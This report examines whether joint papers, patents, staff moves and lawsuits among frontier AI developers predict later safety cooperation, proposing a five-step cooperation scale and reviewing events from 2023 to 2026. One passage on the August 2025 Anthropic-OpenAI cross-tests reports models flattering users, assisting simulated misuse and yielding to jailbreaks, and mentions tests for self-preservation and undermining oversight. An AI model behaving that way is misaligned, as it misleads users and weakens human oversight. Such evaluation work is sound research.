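# Reading joint papers, patents, staff moves and lawsuits for signs that AI developers will cooperate on safety

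## The public records and the question put to them

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. The main ones are Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Elon Musk's xAI, which *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) calls SpaceXAI. These companies compete for customers, researchers and computing power. They also deal with one another, and some of those dealings leave a public record.

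A trace is a public record of contact or conflict between two firms. Five kinds matter most for AI developers:

- A joint paper is a research paper with authors from both firms.
- A joint patent, or co-patent, belongs to both firms. Cross-licences, by which firms let each other use their patents, are a close relative.
- A shared committee seat arises when employees of both firms sit on the same standards body or working group.
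- A staff move is a person leaving one firm to work for the other.
- A lawsuit is a court case between the two.

The question is whether a public record linking two rival developers, such as a joint paper or a lawsuit, makes later safety cooperation between them more likely, and by how much. Safety cooperation means action that competing developers take together to reduce harm from AI, beyond what each does alone. The natural unit for counting is a pair of developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so five firms make ten pairs.

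AI companies negotiate in private, so outsiders can't watch the talks directly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had already been discussing a common standards body by then. Three days after Amodei's call, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company's safety talks with the other two had been going on for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anyone relying on announcements heard about the talks late, and might never have heard about them if they had failed early. Papers, patents and court filings appear whether or not talks are under way, and anyone can look them up, but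 they record things other than willingness to cooperate on safety.

### Four reasons a trace might be informative

Two researchers who have written a paper together know how to reach each other. If one finds a flaw that affects both companies' models, he or she can warn the other within an afternoon. This is the channel explanation, and most of the evidence for it comes from research on alliances, formal agreements between firms to develop, share or license technology. For *Where Do Interorganizational Networks Come From?*, Gulati and Gargiulo (1999) interviewed 153 managers who worked on alliances at 11 multinational corporations. One manager said of the company's partners that "we learn about many of their product goals very early on". Rosenkopf and Padula (2008) likewise describe earlier ties between two firms as a reliable channel for learning about a partner.

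Trust is a separate matter, since people who know how to contact a rival may have good reason not to. A firm entering an alliance risks that its partner will contribute little or use shared information against it. Gulati and Gargiulo argue that a history of dealings lowers this risk because each side has seen how the other behaves. If so, bad dealings should reduce trust. *Working Together and Working It Out*, by Lumineau and Oxley, examines 102 contract disputes from the files of one European law firm. It raises the possibility that earlier conflict may erode the trust built through repeated business, making the next dispute harder to settle in private. Those disputes were between buyers and suppliers, though, and rivals may behave differently.

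The trace may also have no effect on cooperation. Suppose two companies both employ many people who worry about the same danger. Those people will write papers together and press their employers to cooperate. Their shared worry then leads to both the papers and the cooperation, and neither causes the other. Stuart (1998) found something like this in the semiconductor industry, where firms in crowded technical areas, those with many firms working on similar inventions, formed alliances at the highest rates. Crowding also helped to predict which firms would pair up. But shared interests can just as easily start a race. *Competition and Cooperation* argues, against theories that treat similar firms as natural competitors, that similarity seems about as likely to lead firms to help each other.

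Finally, a trace may be a signal meant for the public. In *Interorganizational Alliances* (2000), a later study of semiconductor producers, Stuart found that young and small firms gained more from large, innovative partners than old and large firms did. That fits the idea that a well-known partner raises a firm's status with customers and other companies. Safety ties can serve the same purpose. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese news report of September 2026, cites an unnamed person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. This person doubted that such organisations really solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new ones to answer public worry. This is one person's opinion, but a forecaster has to allow for the motive it describes.

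The four explanations come apart when one imagines taking the trace away, or faking it.

| Explanation | If the contact had never happened | If the firms fake the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Cooperation is less likely, because staff do not know whom to call | No help: adding a name to a paper introduces nobody |
| Trust | Cooperation is less likely, because neither side has seen how the other behaves | No help, and some harm if one side feels used |
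| Common cause | Cooperation is as likely as before, and the forecaster has one clue fewer | Cooperation is as likely as before, and the fake misleads the forecaster |
| Signal | The firms lose some public credit and look for another way to earn it | The fake works as well as the real thing until somebody finds out |

Which explanation is correct matters less to a forecaster than to someone who wants to bring about cooperation. Joint papers help predict which companies will cooperate even if common cause is the whole story. But a government that pays rival laboratories to write papers together will encourage later cooperation only if the channel or trust explanation is true. Forecasters also have to consider that companies may learn which signals outsiders count and produce them without intending to cooperate. Looking for expensive signals gives some protection, because almost any company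 can issue a joint statement, but lending ten engineers to a shared project for a year costs a lot.

### Base rates and the odds rule

"By how much" needs two quantities. The base rate is the share of comparable pairs that cooperate, before anyone considers a trace. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the trace appears among pairs that later cooperate than among pairs that do not. One line joins them:

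odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the base rate is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, one pair cooperates for every nine that do not, so the odds are 1 to 9. If the trace has a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds become 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2 in 11, or about 18%.

The same sum can be done with 100 hypothetical pairs, of which 10 go on to cooperate and 90 do not. The trace appears in 6 of the 10 (60%) and in 27 of the 90 (30%), which gives a ratio of 2. Of the 33 pairs with the trace, 6 cooperate, or 18% again, so a forecaster who predicted cooperation every time the trace appeared would be wrong about four times out of five. The absence of the trace is also evidence, since only 4 of the 67 pairs without it cooperate, or 6%, compared with 10% of all pairs.

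A ratio below 1, as one might expect for a lawsuit, lowers the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Any trace that every pair has will have a ratio of 1. If all ten pairs of frontier developers had written a paper together, the existence of a joint paper could not distinguish one pair from another, though the number or kind of papers might. Multiplying by the ratio for a second trace is valid only if the two traces are independent once the outcome is known, and among AI companies they often will not be.

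The base rate deserves at least as much attention as the likelihood ratio, because alliances are rare. In *The Impact of Context and Model Choice*, Ghosh, Ranganathan and Rosenkopf (2016) followed large chemical companies from 1991 to 2000 and found that about 0.7% of possible pairs formed an alliance in a given year. The figure was about 1% in the earlier study they set out to replicate. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises 0.7% to only about 1.4%.

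Five AI companies facing the same public pressure may well cooperate more readily than two chemical companies drawn from a list of 150. But nobody can measure their rate of cooperation precisely, because five companies form only ten pairs. One pair more or less changes the rate by ten percentage points, and a single agreement among three firms creates three cooperating pairs.

### Evidence from alliances

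Ranjay Gulati's 1995 study, *Social Structure and Alliance Formation Patterns*, is the standard evidence that past ties predict new ones. Gulati used alliance records from several industries between 1970 and 1989 to see which firms chose each other as partners. Firms that had allied before were more likely to ally again, and firms with a partner in common were more likely to ally for the first time.

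Gulati and Gargiulo then built a fuller model, using a sample of 166 large American, European and Japanese companies: 62 in new materials, 52 in automotive products and 52 in industrial automation. For every possible pair within each industry, they recorded whether the pair formed a new alliance in each year from 1981 to 1989 and how many it had formed in the previous five years. Past alliances raised the chance of a new one in every version of the model that included them. The estimated effect fell by almost half, from a coefficient of 1.38 to 0.73, when the model also included common partners, so some of the apparent effect of past alliances probably came from the network around the pair. Past a certain number, further alliances between the same two firms made another one less likely. A company's history with the particular partner had a detectable effect but its general experience of alliances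 did not, which is a good reason to count by pair.

Ghosh and colleagues estimated the size of the effect with a model that predicts a whole network of alliances at once, because one firm's choice of partner affects everyone else's. Among semiconductor companies in the 1990s, each previous alliance between two firms roughly doubled the odds of another (the coefficient is 0.69 on a logarithmic scale, and e^0.69 is about 2). Among chemical companies in the same decade, the estimate was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

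A doubling of the odds corresponds to a likelihood ratio below 2, because the model compares pairs that have a past alliance with pairs that have none, while a base rate covers both groups. The ratio is close to 2 when past alliances are rare. But if 30% of the non-cooperating pairs have the trace, as in the imaginary hundred above, it is only about 1.5, and a base rate of 10% rises to 15% instead of 18%.

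Similarity predicted alliances about as well as history did. Among the semiconductor firms, being in the same line of business also roughly doubled the odds of an alliance, and having the same home country multiplied them by about 1.75. Frontier developers are all American-owned and sell much the same product, so similarity may raise the chances of all ten pairs but can't distinguish between them. Studies also differ on whether similarity makes alliances more likely. Gulati and Gargiulo found more alliances between firms from different regions and different parts of an industry, and reasoned that such firms have more to offer each other.

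Ghosh and colleagues think the stage of the industry explains why past ties mattered in semiconductors but not in chemicals. Chemical companies were consolidating, with 2,866 mergers, divestitures and asset sales in the decade, up from 931 in the previous one, and their technology was fairly settled. Semiconductor technology was changing fast and the industry was less concentrated. Frontier AI has fast-changing technology, like semiconductors, but is concentrated, like chemicals, so the comparison does not settle which pattern to expect.

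### From alliances to safety

The main difficulty is that most studies of this kind predict commercial alliances, not safety cooperation. Both partners in an alliance expect to gain, but a safety measure may require a company to delay a product or admit a failure. Most of the benefit then goes to the public, and a rival that doesn't take part keeps its sales. Huamani and Chan list competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown of AI development. An alliance also needs only two willing firms, whereas a slowdown may achieve little if one strong competitor ignores it.

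Antitrust law complicates the comparison further, because agreements between competitors can break it. Two companies with good reason to trust each other might still hold back on a lawyer's advice. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety. But Claims Journal reports that two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain dangers, including loss of control over AI systems.

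The public records also differ from the clues used in the alliance studies, which are mostly past alliances. A joint paper or a staff move is a much weaker connection. Gulati and Gargiulo suggest that engineers moving between Silicon Valley firms might provide the information that past alliances provide elsewhere, but they did not test the idea.

Some of the findings should still carry over. A company that tells a rival about a weakness in its own model runs much the same risk as one that shares designs with an alliance partner, and knowing the people on the other side should help in both cases. The findings are least likely to apply to measures that reduce sales, because the obstacle there is money, which familiarity doesn't remove. If a forecaster has only the alliance studies to go on, a ratio of 2 seems generous even for a substantial past tie, and a ratio much closer to 1 is a safer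 starting point for a single joint paper or one engineer's change of employer.

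## Deciding what counts as cooperation on safety

A forecaster has to decide what counts as cooperation before reading any papers, patents or court filings. AI developers have done so many different things together since 2023 that someone who chooses the definition afterwards can make almost any sign look like a good predictor.

The base rate of cooperation among the five frontier developers depends heavily on what counts as cooperation. All five signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, so if signing counts, all ten pairs have cooperated and the rate is 100%. If cooperation requires planning a joint standards body, the rate is 30%, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning one and form three of the ten pairs. If it requires publishing safety tests of each other's models, the rate is 10%, because only Anthropic and OpenAI have done that.

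If a definition counts 100% of pairs as cooperating, no trace can distinguish one pair from another, and if it counts only 10%, a single coincidence is enough to mislead. Suppose more researchers had moved between Anthropic and OpenAI than between any other two developers. A forecaster who noticed this and then chose mutual testing as the outcome would find that staff moves identified exactly the right pair. With the standards body as the outcome, staff moves would have missed two of the three cooperating pairs. Either definition would be acceptable if the forecaster had written it down before looking at the staff moves.

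The written rule should list the acts that count, the companies it covers and a closing date. It should also name the people who will settle doubtful cases, preferably two who score separately and haven't seen the evidence from papers, patents, staff moves and lawsuits.

The definition of cooperation must also separate traces from outcomes, because some events could count as either. Joining an industry body is a way of cooperating, but it also leaves a trace, a shared committee seat, because it puts employees of rival firms on the same working groups. Counting the same membership as both trace and outcome would mean using an event to predict itself. To avoid this, the analysis should use each event only once and count only traces that predate the outcome.

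### A scale of five steps

| Step | Test | What fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parallel public statements | Have two or more competitors publicly taken the same position on a safety question? | A proposal that no rival has taken up |
| 2. Sharing of findings | Has one competitor given another safety information that was not already public? | A blog post that anyone can read |
| 3. Testing of each other's models | Has one company tested a rival's model with the rival's agreement, and passed on the results? | Buying ordinary access and publishing a comparison |
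| 4. Common standards with outside audit | Do the same written requirements apply to two or more competitors, and does somebody independent check them? | Each company hiring an auditor to check its own rules |
| 5. Joint restraint on development | Has one competitor delayed or given up something on condition that another does the same? | Two companies slowing down separately |

The steps are ordered roughly by how much a company has to give up to take each one. Safety cooperation as defined earlier starts at step 2, because companies can make the matching statements in step 1 without doing anything together. The scale includes step 1 because it is the most common event in the record and forecasters need a way to classify it.

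Companies can skip steps. For example, two developers may test each other's models without any common standard. The step numbers are only labels, so averaging them would be meaningless. The steps reflect how closely rivals act together, not how much harm their cooperation prevents. One timely warning at step 2 could do more good than a weak standard at step 4.

Each event needs two marks, one for what the companies promised and one for what they have delivered. If they deliver in private, the second mark should be "unknown", because a zero would count secrecy as a failure to deliver.

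### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. They pledged to share best practices with one another, lawmakers and researchers, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). The founders also promised an advisory board, a charter and funding, with a working group and an executive board to lead the work, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. These arrangements are for running an organisation and do not limit what a member may build or sell.

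Within months, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* introduced the body's first director, a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, and a working group paper on red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The four companies and several philanthropic donors paid for the fund, which doesn't fit the scale well because the companies were paying outsiders rather than sharing information with each other. The red-teaming paper is a better candidate for step 2, at least if the members compared unpublished experience to write it.

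In March 2025 the Forum announced a firmer commitment, an agreement signed by all its members to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and capabilities that might be dangerous. Amazon and Meta had joined by then, so the agreement covered four of the five frontier developers, all but xAI. This is a clear promise of step 2, but it is harder to judge whether members keep it, because they exchange the information privately.

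### The tests of August 2025

In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on 27 August. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine human oversight. The two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, and every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

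OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they followed a developer's instructions well even when a user tried to override them. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions chosen to provoke invented answers, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70%, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

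The exercise passes the test for step 3, but it was small. It involved two companies, happened once, and covered models already on sale. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results appeared. Neither company promised to repeat the exercise or to fix what the other had found.

Relations between the two companies were fairly cool at the time. Wired reported on 1 August that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tools ahead of the GPT-5 launch, in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was normal in the industry.

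A forecaster who defined the outcome loosely as "better relations" could have cited this month's events for either answer. On the scale, the month counts as a delivered step 3, and the commercial dispute belongs with lawsuits among the traces of conflict. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it said that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

### Two calls for action in 2026

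On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He preferred a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, to a new federal agency. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), traces the later joint plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to this proposal. When Hassabis made the proposal, it was one executive's idea and did not reach step 1. It reached step 1 by 15 September, when OpenAI confirmed the three companies' talks, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

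In his September essay, Amodei also called for developers to control how fast they build frontier models, according to 李. This is similar to step 5.

An essay has no signatories, so the evidence of who endorsed it is what other executives said afterwards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to endorsing it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and called for national and international standards. Six days later he said on television that "we are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before he said this, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.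 Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, says other developers also called for pacing, and describes Amodei's call as the loudest.

The Chinese site that published 李's report also ran a headline in which Amodei said that Anthropic would slow its own research for safety reasons. If both companies did slow down, that may have been valuable, but it would not be joint restraint, because neither is reported to have made its slowdown conditional on the other's. This matters for forecasting because a company that slows down alone may be reacting to fears about its own model, and can speed up again without breaking a promise to anyone. When Amodei spoke at the White House on 29 September, he said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

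### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The joint body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would come nearest to step 4. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan to go ahead without government oversight and launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No report of a launch had appeared by 6 December 2026.

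The three companies originally wanted to work with the government. There are two accounts of why that failed, and both may be true. Stan reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. 李 adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

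As 李 describes it, the Authority would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn developers' voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that the Center had the resources to do all of it.

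Membership is also unsettled. The planners expected the first round of assessments to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, though a developer could be included later if its model were capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the Authority would become a barrier to entry, with the largest companies writing rules for competitors who had no say in them. Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, does not appear among the companies behind the plan.

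The comparison with FINRA makes the proposed Authority look stronger than it would be. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, and brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. No government would supervise the Authority, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. If a member failed an audit, the others might be able to threaten it only with expulsion and bad publicity.

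A launch would therefore not be enough to mark step 4 as delivered. An outside auditor should first have checked at least two members against the same written requirements.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed a short voluntary pledge. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives its title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but their companies did not sign.

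Mascellino sets out four layers of control. A company first monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

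Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. At first it had no dates either. The companies agreed some at a meeting with Trump's AI task force on 3 December:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
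| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet every deadline with a signed contract, a small team and a document it wrote itself.

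So far the accord has delivered step 1, although the external auditor makes it look like step 4. The White House's wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards" and doesn't require the companies' standards to match, so six auditors could each check a different company against a different rulebook. The accord's regular meetings could lead to step 4 if they produce a common text and the auditors use it.

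### The Paris Call and the cryptography statement

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). An alert would count as step 2 once a signatory sends it to a rival.

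Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, while Microsoft did the reverse. Whether a company signs evidently depends a good deal on who asks, and a forecaster who looked only at the Washington list would get a different picture of who cooperates from one who looked only at the Paris list.

The latest case involves only Anthropic and OpenAI, which had found weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep data secret, and had told the US government. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, they announced that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research, although The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies for one. The Jerusalem Post reports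 that the White House had already said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

The two rivals had to agree on every word of the statement, which takes more effort than making similar remarks in separate interviews. Restricting access is also a form of restraint, though it limits the spread of findings rather than the development of models, and neither company said its restrictions depended on the other's. Step 1 is the safest rating until more is known about what the companies told each other.

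| Event | Companies taking part | Notable absences | What binds them | Promised | Delivered by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; later Amazon and Meta | xAI | Membership rules | Step 2 | Step 2 in part |
| Forum's information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | The Forum's members | xAI | A signed agreement | Step 2 | Mostly unknown |
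| Mutual tests, August 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, Meta, xAI | Nothing after the pilot | Step 3 | Step 3 |
| Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Google DeepMind's chief executive | All rivals, on the day | Nothing | None | Below step 1 |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive, with similar statements from OpenAI's | No signature list | Nothing | None; a call for step 5 | Step 1 |
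| Standards Authority, planned | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Nothing yet | Step 4 | Step 1; not launched |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft | A voluntary pledge without penalties | Step 1, with meetings on standards | Step 1 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Google, Meta | A declaration without deadlines | Step 2 | Step 1 |
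| Cryptography statement, December 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, Meta, xAI | Their public word | Step 1, with separate restrictions | Step 1 |

### A pledge brokered by a government

Many of the events above involve a government, the White House accord most directly. The accord could count as cooperation because rivals signed the same document on the same day. But the president invited them, and if all five frontier developers signed because refusing a president is awkward, their signatures are weak evidence about the relationship between any two of them.

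Most of the difficult examples can be sorted by asking whether every signatory could keep the promise without ever speaking to another. Companies could put the four layers of control in place separately, since each can hire its own auditor and convene its own board, but the regular meetings require them to talk. So the signing counts as step 1, and anything higher counts from the day two signatories do something together, such as adopting a common standard.

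Even "brokered by a government" is not quite accurate, because company executives did much of the coordinating. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to Zuckerberg, who had discussed it with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang helped to gather support. According to 李, these were also the two men who had opposed a body with government participation. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". He and Huang may have wanted better safety practices, or a mild pledge that would make stricter rules look unnecessary, or both.

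Such pledges are still worth tracking, because real joint work sometimes follows. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's founders signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems. Within months they set up the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum presented as an important part of keeping that promise. Under the rule above, the signatures would count as step 1 and the fund as a separate event with its own date.

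The rule has a drawback. Rivals may be able to reach step 5, the most demanding kind of cooperation, only with a government's help, because each needs some assurance that the others will not race ahead. A forecaster who excluded every event involving a government could miss the most likely route to that step. It is better to keep these events, note the government's involvement, and check whether the forecast changes without them.

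### Sharing information about copiers

The other hard case is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. By doing this on a large scale without permission, an outsider can cheaply copy some of a rival's abilities. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors doing this.

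The companies have a safety argument for sharing this information, because a copy can inherit dangerous abilities without the original developer's safeguards, and its maker may release it to anyone. They also have a commercial motive, since a cheap copy takes customers from all three. They would very probably share the same information even if the copies were perfectly safe.

A strict rule against commercial motives would exclude too much. Companies also protect their sales when they warn each other about hackers, and those warnings should count. Motives are also hard to observe, and it is easier to establish what the information allows the recipient to do. A warning about a weakness in the recipient's own model helps it make that model safer, while a list of accounts that belong to a suspected copier mainly helps it keep a competitor out. Sharing such a list is also more likely to raise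 antitrust questions, because it involves rivals acting together against another competitor.

The sharing passes the test for step 2 if the information was not already public and bears on a real danger. The forecaster should mark it as commercially useful and calculate the results with and without it. The list of cooperating pairs will hardly change, because all three companies had already signed the Forum's agreement. The evidence of delivery changes more, because this is one of the few uses of the Forum's private channel that outsiders know about. However the forecaster marks it, the sharing is weak evidence about step 5, because the companies protect their sales by sharing the names of copiers, whereas joint restraint would require them to give up some sales.

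## Counting joint papers

Research papers are the easiest of the five traces to collect, because most are free to read and list each author's employer on the first page. Counts of joint papers are harder to interpret. A forecaster has to choose which papers to search, work out who employed each author, decide how much a shared paper should count, and compare the total with the number expected by chance, given how much each company publishes. Each choice can change which two developers appear closest.

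### Choosing the papers

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences. They kept those matching at least one of 216 keywords, then had a language model discard any that didn't really concern AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442. They excluded preprints, which authors post online before peer review, partly because the same work often reappears at a conference and would be counted twice.

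For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled 1,780 safety papers by adding preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers. They included preprints because new safety research often comes out as a preprint or a blog post.

Preprints are worth including when counting a pair of developers' joint papers. Rival companies probably write few papers together, so leaving out two or three could miss most of a pair's joint work. Conferences also publish little on some subjects. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 2,328 AI safety papers between 2019 and 2026, but only nine were about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. If a paper appears both as a preprint and at a conference, the duplicate is easy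 to remove by title.

Databases have gaps too. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites. Searches of company websites can also miss work. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A reader then pointed out that the search had missed a separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts.

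The papers should come from a fixed period that ends before the outcome the forecaster wants to predict. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* used five years of papers, because people enter and leave a field and habits of collaboration change. AI researchers change jobs often enough that three years may be better. The search should also include joint papers on subjects other than safety, marked separately. Two engineers who have written about chip design together know how to reach each other, which is enough for the channel explanation, but their paper is little evidence of a shared worry over safety.

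### Assigning authors to employers

The employer printed on the paper is the best starting point, but companies and universities appear under many names. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted employers from the files of 20,549 conference papers because the usual databases left many out. They found 25,581 different ways of writing an institution's name, and software matched 22,408 of these to 2,648 institutions. They classified 1,842 institutions as academic or commercial by hand, which took about 35 hours.

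With only five developers the job is much smaller, though DeepMind and Google Brain both have to be counted under Google. A language model can do the first pass. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, tested three models on 100 hand-checked records, and the models correctly sorted between 86% and 91% of them into academic, industry, mixed or unknown. That may be accurate enough for their collection of 127,065 preprints. But if two developers have only four papers in common, one mistake changes the count by a quarter, so a person should read the first page of every paper that seems to join two developers.

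Each author should count for the company that employed them while they did the work. Someone who finishes a project at OpenAI, moves to Anthropic and lists the new employer on the paper can create a link between companies that never worked together. Many papers have a footnote that gives the author's employer at the time of the work.

Some authors have two employers, often a university and a company. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to one employer, giving priority to the companies and universities they were studying. The same rule suits a study of developers, because it counts a developer's employee who is also a part-time professor under the developer, not the university.

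### Weighting the links

The simplest method, full counting, gives every link a weight of 1. Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016) show in *Constructing bibliometric networks* that this can badly distort a network. They linked 750 universities through 1.28 million papers from 2014. Only 702 papers, about 0.05%, had authors at more than 20 of the universities, but they produced 62% of all the links. One paper with authors at 151 universities produced 11,325 links (151 × 150 / 2). The map drawn by full counting jumbled together universities from most countries. Giving less weight to papers with authors at many universities separated the universities largely into national groups.

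Their remedy, fractional counting, is equivalent to a rule Newman had proposed earlier. Newman assumed that scientists divide their time equally among their co-authors, so each link on a paper with n authors gets a weight of 1/(n − 1). If two people have written three papers together, with four, two and three authors, their link has a total weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or about 1.83.

Doctoral students in social science at Columbia University used a milder discount in their 2026 study of 200 AI safety papers:

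link between two authors = 1/√(n − 1)

A two-author paper gives its authors a link of 1, and a 40-author paper gives each pair of its authors a link of 1/√39, or 0.16. The students call this Newman's weighting, but Newman's own rule would give 1/39, or 0.026. Under Newman's rule, a paper adds exactly 1 to each author's total, however many people wrote it. Under the students' rule, a 40-author paper adds 39 × 0.16, or about 6.2, to each author's total, so large papers still count for more than small ones.

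For links between institutions they used a different formula, where a and b are the numbers of authors from each side:

link between two institutions = ln(1 + a × b)

The idea is that more points of contact mean a stronger tie. Five authors from each side give ln(26), or 3.26, while nine from one and one from the other give ln(10), or 2.30. The formula doesn't include the number of other institutions that worked on the paper.

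| Paper | Authors from the two institutions | Author link, 1/√(n − 1) | Author link, Newman's rule | Institution link, ln(1 + a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 authors | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 authors | 5 and 5 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3.26 |
| 10 authors | 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 40 authors, 38 from elsewhere | 1 and 1 | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0.69 |

The last row shows the weakness of the institution formula, which gives two employers the same link whether their two researchers wrote a paper by themselves or were among 40 signatories.

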